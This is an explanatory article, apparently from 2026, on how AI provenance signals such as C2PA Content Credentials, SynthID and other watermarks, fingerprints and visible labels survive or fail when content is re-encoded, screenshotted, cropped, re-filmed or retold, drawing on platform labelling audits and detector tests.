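# What happens to AI provenance signals when content is copied, re-filmed, retold or performed

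## Watermarks, signed metadata and labels, and the ways a copy can lose them

AI provenance signals are marks and records that show an AI system made or altered a picture, recording or text. Companies that run generators add them because the output has become hard to tell from photographs, recorded speech and human writing, and increasingly because the law requires it. European rules, for example, now require machine-readable marks on synthetic output. A company may attach a signed record to the file (signed metadata), hide a pattern in the content (a watermark), or add a notice that people can see or hear (a label).

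These signals are added when content is created, but most people encounter it much later. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US standards agency, divides the life of synthetic content into creation, publication and consumption, and counts print and radio as publication channels. Along the way, someone may take a screenshot, film a television, paraphrase an article or sing a generated song. Whether a signal survives depends on where it was placed and how much of the original the copy keeps.

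### Where each signal sits and who can read it

Signed metadata is usually stored in the same file as the content, but separately from the pixels or sound samples. The main open standard for it is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body of AI developers, news organisations and platforms. The signed record is called a manifest. To make one, software records statements about the file, such as which tool produced it and what edits followed. For a generative model's output, these include a code for media created by a trained algorithm. The software then computes a hash of the file, a short number derived from its bytes, combines the hash and statements into a claim, and signs the claim with a private key. Because the standard is open, anyone can check the result. A validator verifies the signature, looks for the signer's certificate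 on a list of trusted signers, and recomputes the hash to see whether it still matches.

A manifest that passes validation shows who signed it and that the signed material has not changed since, but not that its statements are true or that a pictured event took place. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) likewise distinguishes the history of a file from the truth of what it depicts.

An invisible watermark sits inside the content. In a picture, software shifts pixel values by amounts too small for people to notice. In text, the pattern is in the choice of words. In one simple scheme, a secret key and the preceding word together pick out part of the vocabulary, the generator uses those words slightly more often, and a detector that holds the key counts them. According to *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Google and Anthropic use a watermark called SynthID-Text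 in their assistants Gemini and Claude, while OpenAI offers developers an optional watermark called textGrain and has been rolling it out to its coding tool Codex in the European Union. Some watermarks carry no information beyond their presence, while others carry an identification number that leads to a manifest in a database.

Reading a watermark requires the right detector, and companies differ in whom they allow to use it. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes private watermarks, which only a company's own staff can read, from restricted ones, which selected journalists or platforms can also read, and public ones. Limiting access helps prevent what security researchers call an oracle attack, in which someone with unlimited access to a detector repeatedly alters an image and tests it until the watermark no longer registers.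 But it also means that ordinary readers cannot check for themselves.

A label is a notice that people can see or hear, such as a word in the corner of a video, a spoken notice, or a line under a post. People need no tool to read it, but it takes little skill to crop out or forge. If a platform displays the label next to the picture instead of inside it, the label is not part of the file, so a downloaded copy does not include it.

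A fingerprint is a compact code that a service computes from the picture or sound and stores in a database, without adding anything to the content. To check a copy, the service computes the copy's code and looks for a near match. This works on old archives and on copies that have lost every other signal, as long as somebody registered the original and whoever is checking can query the database.

### Hard and soft binding

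The hash in a manifest is a hard binding, which means it matches only the exact file that the software signed. Changing any byte it covers changes the hash, even if no viewer could see the difference. This is useful for catching tampering, but Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026) point out in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* that the binding is also lost whenever those bytes change.

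A soft binding is a watermark or fingerprint used to find a manifest that has been separated from its content. C2PA's guidance for implementers gives the example of a news publisher's signed photograph that loses its manifest when a social platform resizes it. A reader's browser plug-in computes the soft binding from the resized copy and queries a repository, which returns the original manifest if the publisher stored a copy there beforehand. Because fingerprints match only approximately, C2PA recommends that a person compare the two pictures before relying on the result.

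A recovered manifest gives less assurance than an intact one, according to Microsoft's analysis. Young and colleagues examined 60 possible combinations of results from manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks, and found that 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either the file still carried a valid manifest whose hash matched, or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched. A recompressed copy meets neither condition. A viewer can learn that the picture closely resembles one that a known company signed, but has no cryptographic assurance that nobody has altered it since.

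Soft bindings can also produce a match where there should be none. A detector's false-positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it wrongly reports as marked. Many text watermarks have an advertised rate of 1%, but this is an average over all the secret keys a company might have drawn, and the company draws one key and uses it on everything. Dao and colleagues give the example of a scheme in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, but a company with an unlucky key gets 10%. In their tests at an advertised rate of 1%, the SynthID text detector did not meet that rate on Python code with any key. Their reconstruction of textGrain from OpenAI's technical report averaged close to 1%, but some keys were well above that.

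Detectors can also report watermarks in images that have none. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran the decoders of TrustMark, an open image watermark, on 85 unmarked images, and the decoders reported a mark on 5.9 to 15.3% of them, depending on the variant. To reduce these errors, they propose testing for the specific number the checker expects instead of accepting any valid one. With fingerprints, false matches increase as the database grows. Even at a false-match rate of one in ten million per comparison, a search through ten million registered images would return about one wrong match for each picture submitted. At that rate, the best fingerprint they tested found 75.5% of altered copies, and the best one licensed for commercial use found 65.0%.

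### Five kinds of copying

It helps to order the kinds of copying by how much of the original each one replaces. Going by how the signals work, one would expect roughly this:

| Kind of copying | What carries over | Embedded manifest | Invisible watermark | Label inside the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding on upload | Nearly the same pixels or samples, in new bytes | Dropped, or no longer matches | Usually readable | Stays |
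| Screen capture | The displayed pixels, at the screen's size | Gone | Often readable | Stays unless cropped |
| Recapture | An approximate picture or sound | Gone | Weakened; depends on the design | Stays if in frame or audible |
| Rewording | The meaning and some of the words | Gone | Fades as the words change | Stays only if the writer keeps it |
| Re-performance | The script, the tune, the meaning | Gone | Gone from picture and sound | Gone unless the performer repeats it |

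**Re-encoding on upload.** A platform that receives a video normally decodes it and compresses it again, at sizes that suit its viewers' screens and connections. This changes the bytes, so a hard binding no longer matches, but it barely changes the picture, so a watermark can easily survive. Kazempourradi and colleagues rank only watermarks whose decoders recover at least 95% of the hidden bits after one routine compression. A platform that supports Content Credentials can sign a new manifest that records the conversion, but on other platforms the record ends at the upload.

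**Screen capture.** A screenshot or screen recording saves the image the device has prepared for its display. That image doesn't include the original file's metadata, so no setting on the file can carry the metadata over. From the original file, the capture keeps only the pixels, rescaled to the screen, possibly with buttons and captions around them. It may also include a platform's label, if the label was on the screen and the person didn't crop it out.

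**Recapture** means photographing, filming or recording content as it is displayed, printed or played. A camera adds glare, interference patterns and a change of angle, while a microphone picks up echo and noise. No pixel in the new image corresponds exactly to a pixel in the old one. Some watermarks are designed for this, such as StegaStamp (2020), which targets printed and re-photographed images, but there is no particular reason to expect a watermark to survive such distortions if it wasn't trained on them. Forensic detectors, which look for traces of generation and need no mark, are not a reliable fallback. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison in which established detectors scored between 0.1% and 46.3% on re-digitised fakes.

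A watermark in a text's choice of words fades when a person or another model paraphrases, translates or summarises the text. Young and colleagues consider every text watermark vulnerable to such rewording, and weak on short passages. Copying and pasting keeps all the words but may lose the manifest. Since version 2.3 of its specification, C2PA has allowed a manifest inside plain text as a run of invisible characters, which software that strips unusual characters would delete without anyone noticing.

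In **re-performance**, a person speaks, sings or acts out what an AI system wrote or generated. The new recording has a real face or voice and none of the original sound or picture, so any watermark in those is lost. Text watermarks are an exception to the ordering, because a performer who reads a watermarked text word for word preserves its word choice, and a transcript could in principle still carry the mark.

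At this end of the scale, it is also unclear what a correct signal would be, because a machine produced the words but not the recording. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) describes a mismatch in the other direction, in which a trusted rendering service puts its mark on a video made from code that a human wrote.

### From the source to the viewer

Survival is only one of the things that have to go right. For a viewer to benefit, the maker must have marked the item, the mark must survive the copying, somebody must check for it, and the result must appear where the viewer will see it. The share of AI-made items that get all the way through is a product:

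*share that reaches viewers = marked at source × survives, if marked × checked, if it survived × shown, if the check found it*

In an invented example, companies mark 80% of AI-made items, 90% of the marks survive, platforms check 30% of the items that still have one, and they show the result for half of the items they check. Out of 1,000 AI-made items, 800 start with a mark, 720 keep it, platforms check 216, and viewers see a notice on 108, or about 11%.

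In this example, a watermark that always survived would raise the total only from 10.8% to 12%, while doubling the share that platforms check would raise it to 21.6%. But if people mostly pass the items on by filming screens, and survival drops from 90% to 10%, the total falls to 1.2%, and no realistic amount of checking makes up for the loss.

Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the probability that it is still recoverable after copying, given that it was recoverable before, for the kinds of copying that media actually go through. A watermark therefore has a separate durability for each route, such as uploads to a given platform or phone recordings. Because the formula uses conditional probabilities, multiplying overall averages can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose half of all marked items go to a platform that preserves every mark and checks nothing, and the other half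 go to one that strips every mark and checks everything. Half the marks survive and platforms check half the items, so multiplying the averages suggests that platforms detect 25% of the marks, but the true figure is zero because no platform checks the items whose marks survive.

### What a blank result is worth

When a check finds no signal, the item is less likely to be AI-made, but the blank result doesn't rule it out. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30% of the items in a stream are AI-made, that 60% of those carry a mark the checker can read, and that the detector has no false positives. Among 1,000 items, 300 are AI-made. Of these, 180 show a mark and 120 come up blank, along with all 700 items that people made. By Bayes' rule, a blank item is AI-made with probability 120 / 820, or about 15%, down from 30% before the check.

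If copying cuts the readable share from 60% to 10%, only 30 of the 300 AI-made items still show a mark and 270 are blank. The probability that a blank item is AI-made is then 270 / 970, about 28%. It was 30% before the check, so the viewer has learned almost nothing. For a starting share *p* and a readable share *r*, the probability is *p*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *pr*), which approaches *p* as *r* approaches zero. Even without copying, a tool that reads only one company's watermark has a low *r* for items made by other companies' systems.

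Copying also makes positive results less reliable. If the detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, then before copying it reports the 180 real marks and about 8 false ones, so about 4% of its reports are wrong. After copying, it reports 30 real marks and about 10 false ones, so about a quarter are wrong. The false-positive rate has not changed, but the detector has fewer real marks left to find.

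Some researchers prefer not to force a yes-or-no answer from such evidence. *Watermarking* (2026) proposes that text detectors return one of three results, with "inconclusive" as an acceptable answer. Jia and colleagues distinguish three cases in which a valid signal is missing: it was never issued, it was lost along the way, or it is present but no longer valid. A photo from an old camera that never signed its images falls into the first case and an AI image stripped of its signal into the second, but the same "no credentials" notice covers both.

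The opposite policy is to treat a blank item as suspicious. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that this would require everyone to attach provenance signals to everything, including human work, and hosts to preserve them. If 90% of the 700 human-made items also carried readable credentials, only 70 of them would be blank, against 120 AI-made ones, and a blank item would have a 63% chance of being AI-made. But a screenshot removes a photographer's manifest just as it removes an AI company's. If copying leaves only 10% of each group with anything readable, 270 AI-made items and 630 human-made ones are blank, and the probability returns to 30%, the share of AI-made items in the whole set.

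## An AI video with Content Credentials uploaded to social platforms

A provenance signal should survive an upload more easily than other forms of copying, because the platform receives the original file with everything still attached. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials. The manifest named Sora and included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". In October 2025 they posted the video to YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, Snapchat, LinkedIn and Pinterest, using the default settings for a new post.

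None of the eight platforms kept the manifest or gave users a way to see it, and seven added no notice. YouTube added one that read "Altered or synthetic content", without mentioning AI. It appeared only in the description, which viewers have to click to open.

Most of these companies had endorsed the standard. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, sat on C2PA's steering committee. TikTok and LinkedIn had announced in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised this only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent ties to the standard, so the result reflects worse on some of the eight platforms than on others. The test used a single clip, so it doesn't show how often a platform labels AI video.

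OpenAI had put other marks on Sora videos, but they gave ordinary viewers little help. Online services offered to remove the visible logo, and some paying users could download clips without it. The version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor Content Credentials. OpenAI also embedded an invisible marker, but only its own staff could check for it.

### How often platforms label AI posts

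In October 2025 Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and found that every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether an item got a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used to upload it.

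Platforms missed some AI content partly because companies recorded AI origin in different ways. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the March audit that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, the press-industry body behind a widely used photo metadata format. But Meta AI used IPTC's format instead of a C2PA manifest, and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed some images that Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised.

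In the newest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues uploaded 17 photorealistic images and videos from ten popular generators on 21 September 2026. All were made from a prompt for a person walking down the street. The researchers used an empty account on each of four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal.

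| Platform | March 2026 audit | September 2026 audit | Sora 2 video in the September audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) | Labelled |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) | Not labelled |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) | Not labelled |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) | Labelled |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested | Not tested |

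The two audits used different generators, which may explain some of the change in Instagram's figure but is unlikely to explain all of it.

One file in the September audit was a Sora 2 video with a valid manifest, so this part of the audit nearly repeated the Post's test eleven months later. Instagram and X labelled the video, but TikTok and YouTube did not. YouTube did label a video from another generator, Luma, that had a visible logo but no machine-readable signal. YouTube had introduced its own detection system by then, which may explain the Luma label, but it's odd that the platform didn't label a video whose signed manifest identified it as AI-made.

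Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect their own companies' signals. This is roughly what one would expect from re-encoding. TikTok consistently added new signals to the downloaded copies, including Content Credentials recording its own AI label, and YouTube added new signals to some copies.

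The researchers left every signal in place in these uploads, but people who post deepfakes may not. To see what happens in ordinary use, the same team collected 10,722 posts using news and politics search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", along with some explicit AI terms, and examined 500 of them by hand. Among the 400 found with the news and politics terms, they judged 43 to be deepfakes, meaning realistic synthetic content that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of those (33%) carried a platform label. The deepfakes among all 500 posts had a median of 160,000 views.

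The 33% is a rough estimate because it is based on only 43 cases. The posts weren't a random sample, but even if they had been, the 95% interval would run from about 20% to 48%. The team also counted only clear cases, so it may have missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts that it could not identify as synthetic had an AI label. The rate is still unsurprisingly lower than in the upload test, since some posters will have used tools that add no signal, and others will have removed the signal or shared a captured copy. The sample cannot show how much each of these contributed.

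### What the platforms have changed

YouTube has made the biggest changes to what viewers see. According to its *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the label for photorealistic AI content now appears directly below the player on long videos and over the picture on short ones (Shorts). Labels for animated, unrealistic or slightly altered material remain in the description. In May 2026 YouTube also began labelling videos that its systems detect as AI-made when the creator has not disclosed it. Creators can remove a label they think is wrong, unless YouTube's own AI tools made the video or its C2PA metadata shows that it is fully generated.

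TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July 2026. In its announcement, C2PA (2026) said TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, creators' own disclosures and other tools. We can't calculate a labelling rate from that figure without knowing how many AI items were uploaded, and TikTok's misses in September show that many still go unlabelled.

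X had no AI labels of its own as recently as January 2026. It now offers one to creators and adds some automatically, but doesn't disclose how it finds the videos. LinkedIn has gone furthest in showing the credentials themselves. In examples Young and colleagues collected with an image from a Microsoft tool, LinkedIn automatically displayed the Content Credentials icon and let viewers click through to the details. In the examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared only after the uploader chose to add one. From January 2027, a California law will require large platforms to detect, keep and display provenance data as far as technically feasible.

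### Why the manifest disappears

A platform can read a video's manifest on upload, record a label in its own database and then discard the manifest. Viewers on that platform see the label, but anyone who downloads the video and posts it elsewhere passes on a file with no credentials. Discarding the manifest can therefore prevent labeling on later uploads, but it cannot be the reason a platform fails to label the first one.

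A video file in a common format such as MP4 consists of sections called boxes. One or more hold the compressed picture and sound, others describe how to play them, and the manifest has its own. The hash in the manifest cannot cover the manifest itself, so C2PA's method hashes the file except for a short list of excluded boxes. C2PA chose to list the boxes to exclude rather than those to include because, with an inclusion list, attackers could add material that changed the video without changing the hash.

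When a platform re-encodes the video, its software writes the compressed picture and sound into a new file. The manifest is not part of the picture or sound, so it is lost unless engineers have written code to copy it.

Copying the old manifest into the new file would not work either. The manifest's hash would no longer match the file, so a validator would correctly report that the file had changed since OpenAI signed it. Viewers would then get a warning about tampering even though the platform had only shrunk the video.

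The proper method is for the platform to sign a new manifest for each version it makes, listing the uploaded file as the parent and recording the conversion as an edit. This takes work, and the platform needs a certificate to do it. C2PA warns that creating a manifest isn't a lightweight operation and advises software makers to do it as rarely as possible, but platforms make several versions of every upload. If file size is the problem, the platform can replace the embedded manifest with a link to a copy stored elsewhere. TikTok's downloads suggest that signing at scale is feasible, at least for a manifest that records the platform's own label.

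A screenshot is different because the screenshot tool never handles the video file, so it has no conversion to record and no manifest to copy or replace. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still lists screenshots, re-encoding and most upload paths as ways to lose a manifest.

### Finding the manifest again

The proposed repair, called durable Content Credentials, combines an embedded manifest with both kinds of soft binding. *Durable Content Credentials*, from the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, describes the process. The software first adds an invisible watermark containing a short identifier and an indication of where the manifest is stored. It then computes a fingerprint, puts the identifier and fingerprint in the manifest, and signs it. Finally, it embeds the manifest in the file and saves another copy on a server. The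 watermark has to come first because it alters the pixels, and the hash must match the altered version.

If a copy turns up without its manifest, a checker decodes the watermark, uses the identifier it contains to fetch the stored manifest, and verifies the signature. It also compares a fingerprint of the copy with the one in the manifest, in case someone has moved the watermark from another picture or the decoder has misread it. If there is no readable watermark, the checker can search by fingerprint instead.

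C2PA has specified a standard web interface for these lookups, along with a list of approved watermark and fingerprint methods, so that one checker can query many companies' databases. In one of its examples, a designer uses an AI tool to make a picture of a famous monument being destroyed by a flood, and adds a watermark. Someone else posts a screenshot of the picture as news. A reader's browser detects the watermark and displays the Content Credentials icon on the picture. When the reader clicks the icon, the browser retrieves the manifest, which shows that the picture is AI-generated.

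A reader can recover the manifest from a screenshot only if the maker added a watermark and stored the manifest where others can query it, the watermark survives the screenshot (which depends on its design), and the reader's software knows where to look. Recovery would have failed at the first condition for the Sora 2 video in the September audit. The video had a manifest, but the Google tool that the researchers used found no watermark in it, and OpenAI's public tool checked only images. If the video had another marker that OpenAI could read privately, it would not have helped a member of the public who had a re-encoded copy.

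Durable credentials also have a privacy drawback. A photographer who doesn't want records of their work on a server can't use them and has to rely on the embedded manifest staying intact until it reaches the publisher. C2PA recommends that repositories let creators redact or remove their records or choose which ones the public can query, but a creator who does so also removes the means of recovering the manifest.

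### What a recovered manifest proves

Microsoft's study can be used to test the repair because it works through what a checker can conclude from each combination of results. Young and colleagues assumed favourable conditions, in which a company creates and signs the content on a secure server, uses all three methods and links its databases. A manifest check then has three possible results, and watermark and fingerprint checks have five each, which makes 75 combinations. They kept the 60 that attacks or errors could plausibly produce, including the 20 high-confidence ones.

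In 16 of those 20, the file still has its manifest and the hash matches, so the repair is unnecessary. The watermark makes a difference only in the other four, where the file's hash matches the one in the stored manifest. This can happen if someone deletes the manifest or replaces it with a false one without changing the picture or sound data, but not with a resized upload or a screenshot.

These are the results for an original and for several kinds of copy:

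| What the checker receives | Watermark check | Fingerprint check | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original file | Any result | Any result | Validates | High |
| Original with only the manifest deleted | Finds manifest, hash matches | Finds manifest, hash matches | Match | High |
| Screenshot | Finds manifest, hash fails | Finds manifest, hash fails | Modified | Low |
| Screenshot | Finds manifest, hash fails | No match | Indeterminate | Low |
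| Screenshot | Nothing readable | Finds manifest, hash fails | Modified | Lowest |
| Screenshot | Nothing readable | No match | Indeterminate | None |

The 60 sets of results are not equally likely, so the 20 that give a firm answer don't mean a file has a one-in-three chance of getting one. Young and colleagues expect most files to end with no usable result until Content Credentials are more common.

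The best available result for the screenshot of the flooded monument is therefore "modified", with low confidence. The only change might be the size, but someone might also have added a banner or altered a sign in the background. Small edits like these can change the picture's meaning while leaving the fingerprint unchanged. The recovered manifest suggests where the screenshot came from but doesn't prove it.

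### Should the public see uncertain results?

Young and colleagues recommend that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results. They would make the rest available to forensic investigators, who can weigh a possible match against other evidence. They worry that ordinary users would trust a weak result too much, and that attackers would exploit this.

In one scenario, an attacker takes a genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to make an insignificant edit, such as filling in a patch of background. The tool correctly signs the result as AI-edited and adds its watermark. A simple checker that reads only the watermark then reports that the photograph is AI-generated or modified, which lets the attacker dismiss a real event as fake. A better checker would show the original and the edited region so that viewers could judge whether the edit mattered.

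I think this is a good argument against announcing "AI" whenever a detector finds a watermark, but a weaker one against showing a recovered manifest. If the watermark in a screenshot leads to the stored record, the viewer can still see the original and the edited region. They can't learn whether anyone changed the picture after it was signed, but a checker could display a note explaining this.

Hiding the uncertain results would also remove most of the benefit of durable credentials, which are meant for copies that have lost their manifest. Re-encoding and screenshots, the usual ways of losing it, also break the hash. Under a strict high-confidence rule, the reader in C2PA's flood example would see no icon. Worse, if a checker found a watermark but did not report it, the reader would see the same blank result for an AI picture as for an ordinary photograph without credentials.

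A lookup that can't rule out later changes is much less helpful for an edited photograph, where the extent of the edit matters, than for a fully generated video. Many viewers of the video mainly want to know whether AI made it, and resizing doesn't change the answer. False matches matter in both cases, though comparing the watermark's record with a fingerprint should catch many of them.

Young and colleagues would accept showing weaker results to the public if companies clearly distinguished them from strong ones. YouTube already makes a similar distinction by letting creators contest labels based on its own uncertain detection, but making the label permanent if C2PA metadata shows that the video is fully generated. A checker that recovers a manifest could similarly show the likely source, state that the copy has changed, and let the person who posted it object.

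## A watermarked image that is screenshotted, cropped or photographed from a screen

A screenshot of an AI picture can lead back to a stored manifest only if a detector can still read the watermark in the pixels. In images and video, people are most likely to encounter SynthID, a watermark that Google announced in 2023 and OpenAI has since adopted. It holds up very well when software resizes, filters or recompresses a picture. There is much less evidence about how well it holds up when someone photographs the screen with a phone.

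### How SynthID marks an image

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of neural networks. The encoder slightly changes the pixel values of a finished picture without visibly altering it. The decoder scores how likely any picture is to contain the mark. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, it doesn't matter which model generated them. Some other watermarks are added during generation, which can leave the picture's quality untouched, but each new generator then needs its own watermark and detector. Google wanted one scheme for all its current and future models.

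During training, the encoder marks a picture, software alters the result at random (with a crop, say, or heavy compression), and the decoder tries to recognise the mark. The decoder also gets unmarked pictures with the same kinds of damage. Training adjusts both networks to reduce the decoder's mistakes, with a limit on how much the encoder may change a picture's appearance. If *f* is the encoder, *g* the decoder, *x* a picture and *τ* a random alteration, the problem is:

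*choose f and g to minimise the average, over x and τ, of loss(g(τ(f(x))), marked) + loss(g(τ(x)), unmarked), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε*

Here *d* measures how different two pictures look and *ε* is the largest difference allowed. A looser limit permits a stronger mark, which is easier to read from a damaged copy but also easier to see. Making the mark carry a longer identification number has a similar drawback.

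The choice of *τ* matters just as much, because the networks are trained only on the alterations engineers include. Gowal and colleagues write that researchers still have a poor understanding of how robustness to one alteration carries over to another. A network may handle an image rotated by 90 degrees but fail on one tilted by a few degrees.

Flat logos, pixel art and sparse line drawings also give the encoder almost no room to hide a watermark. The design allows Google to leave nearly uniform pictures unmarked, so failing to detect a watermark in a simple graphic is even weaker evidence than usual about its origin.

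### What the published tests cover

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 common alterations, including filters, noise, compression, overlaid text and geometric changes. They set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the harshest version of each alteration. SynthID-O detected 99.98% of marked pictures with alterations of random strength and 99.72% with each alteration at its harshest. The next best method, Meta's Watermark Anything, detected 90.62% and 83.37% respectively.

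These are excellent results, but they come from Google's own test of the partner variant, and Google tuned the version in its own products separately. The researchers limited even the "harshest" alterations to ones that, as judged by human raters, kept the picture's meaning and reasonable quality. The results have no category for photographs of a screen or a print.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% would be rather high for a public service. Google says people make about a million verification requests a day. If all of those files were unmarked, a detector with that rate would wrongly flag about a thousand of them daily. Google may well use a stricter threshold. It warns that its public detector gives false alarms in very rare cases, but doesn't give a figure.

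People also try to strip SynthID on purpose. Gowal and colleagues accept that no watermark can be perfectly secure, so they aim to make removal difficult and expensive.

### How many pictures have the mark, and who can look for it

By May 2026 Google's count of marked images and videos had passed 100 billion. The company's figure for October was 180 billion (gen-ai.news, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*, 2026). If both figures are accurate, Google marked more than half a billion new items a day, compared with a million checks. People will never look up most of these items by hand. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run automatically on much of what people share on the web, so they designed theirs to be fast.

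Part of the growth comes from other companies. OpenAI now adds SynthID to material from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer service, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification publication from the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. This partly fixes the problem with the Sora clips, whose invisible marker only OpenAI's staff could read.

In October 2026 Google opened its detection website to everyone, after more than a year of limited testing. The site recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, with Apple to follow "soon" (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). Users must sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account. The terms prohibit bulk checking by software, so a platform could not use the site to screen its uploads (Rijo, 2026,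 *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

Several other companies now have public detectors of their own:

| Detector | What it recognises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Google's SynthID site | Images, video and audio with SynthID marks from four companies | Sign-in required, no bulk checks |
| OpenAI's verification tool | Images and audio from OpenAI's tools, by watermark or C2PA metadata | No video; misses items older than OpenAI's watermark |
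| Meta's detector | Items from Meta's tools, marked with its own Content Seal | Still a preview; videos up to 50 MB |
| TikTok's detector | Images and video from tools owned by its parent, ByteDance | Still a preview; images up to 20 MB, videos up to 100 MB |

Nvidia also offers newsrooms a forensic detector for video, which needs no watermark. The EBU team had mixed results with its demonstration version.

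A user can get the wrong answer even when a detector reads the mark correctly. Before October most people checked for SynthID by asking Google's Gemini chatbot, which recognises only Google's own marks. In *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk describes how Gemini gave contradictory answers about the same video. To find out why, Schenk made a picture and a video with Gemini, took a real photograph and a real video of a colleague's face, and uploaded them in pairs in four separate chats, with the real item first in two chats and the AI item first in the other two.

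In all four, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when Schenk asked about the second, so it cleared AI pictures or flagged real ones depending only on which file came first. Colleagues at Lead Stories reproduced the fault with other files, including a picture followed by a video. Each time, Gemini displayed a notice that it was contacting a verification tool, so the error probably arose between the detector and the chatbot's reply. Google told Lead Stories on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the problem, and the site's tests seemed to confirm this. Anyone who relied on a second or third answer in the same chat before then may have recorded a wrong result.

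### Screenshots and crops

A screenshot combines rescaling, cropping, overlaid text and, once someone shares it, compression, all of which SynthID's designers trained for. Gowal and colleagues don't report results for screenshots separately. The nearest category is probably combined alterations, where SynthID-O detected the watermark in 99.96% of pictures when the alterations were of random strength and 98.06% when they were harshest. Most screenshots alter the image less than the harshest combinations do, so the watermark should usually survive.

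OpenAI's tool does not accept video, so some journalists already check a screenshot from a suspicious clip instead, according to EBU Spotlight. A positive result is informative, but if the tool finds nothing, there could be several reasons, including that the clip came from another company's AI.

A watermark can be harder to detect after cropping than after compression, because cropping removes part of the mark and shifts the rest. Many decoders resize every image to a fixed size before reading it, which enlarges a cropped picture along with the pattern inside it. In Google's tests on copies with altered geometry, SynthID-O detected 99.98% and Watermark Anything 84%. VideoSeal, another open watermark from Meta, detected 67%, and StegaStamp, which was designed for photographed prints, only 25%.

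Meta has since introduced Content Seal, an invisible watermark for its image generator, Muse Image. At the launch in July 2026 the company said that the mark would survive when people "cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted" a picture, as Yildirim (2026), in *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*, recounts. Reuters tested this within days. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*, report that Meta's detector verified all 40 of the original pictures but missed 55% of them, or 22, once the reporters had cropped them to between a third and a half of their original size. (Yildirim's summary has the figure the wrong way round, as the share that Meta's tool identified.)

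The test used only 40 pictures, so the true miss rate for crops like these could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 69%. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. That is a fair description of how watermarks work, but keeping only a third or half of a picture is fairly ordinary when cutting out a caption or focusing on one face.

Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great leap from zero. She is right about positive results, but for blank results it matters a lot whether the detector reads 90% of the marks or 45%, as with Reuters' crops. Suppose, for simplicity, that 30% of the items in a stream are AI-made, all by Meta's generator. An item with a blank result then has about a 4% chance of being AI-made if the detector reads 90% of the marks, and about a 19% chance if it reads 45%.

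### What a camera does to a displayed picture

The EBU team found that SynthID failed to detect the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing a picture made with Google's AI. The team gave no details of the phone, angle or screen, and one failure can't establish a failure rate. Still, there are good physical reasons to expect detection problems, because a camera changes a picture in ways that a screenshot does not.

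A photograph of a screen usually has **perspective** distortion, because people rarely hold a phone exactly parallel to the screen. The near side of the picture comes out larger than the far side, so the hidden pattern is stretched in one place and squeezed in another and no longer has the regular spacing the decoder is designed to detect. The photograph usually also includes the edge of the monitor and some of the room, so the decoder may fail to locate where the picture begins.

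**Moiré** is the rippling pattern that appears when one fine grid is seen through another, here the screen's pixels and the camera's sensor. If each sensor pixel covers the width of 1.05 screen pixels, the sensor can't resolve the screen's grid and instead records a false pattern that repeats about every 20 sensor pixels. These bands can be much stronger than the watermark and can have the same scale.

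Photographing a screen also changes colour and light. The screen's red, green and blue don't match those the camera sensor measures, the phone automatically adjusts exposure and white balance, and a lamp may leave a bright patch on the image. These changes may damage a watermark that depends on small differences in colour.

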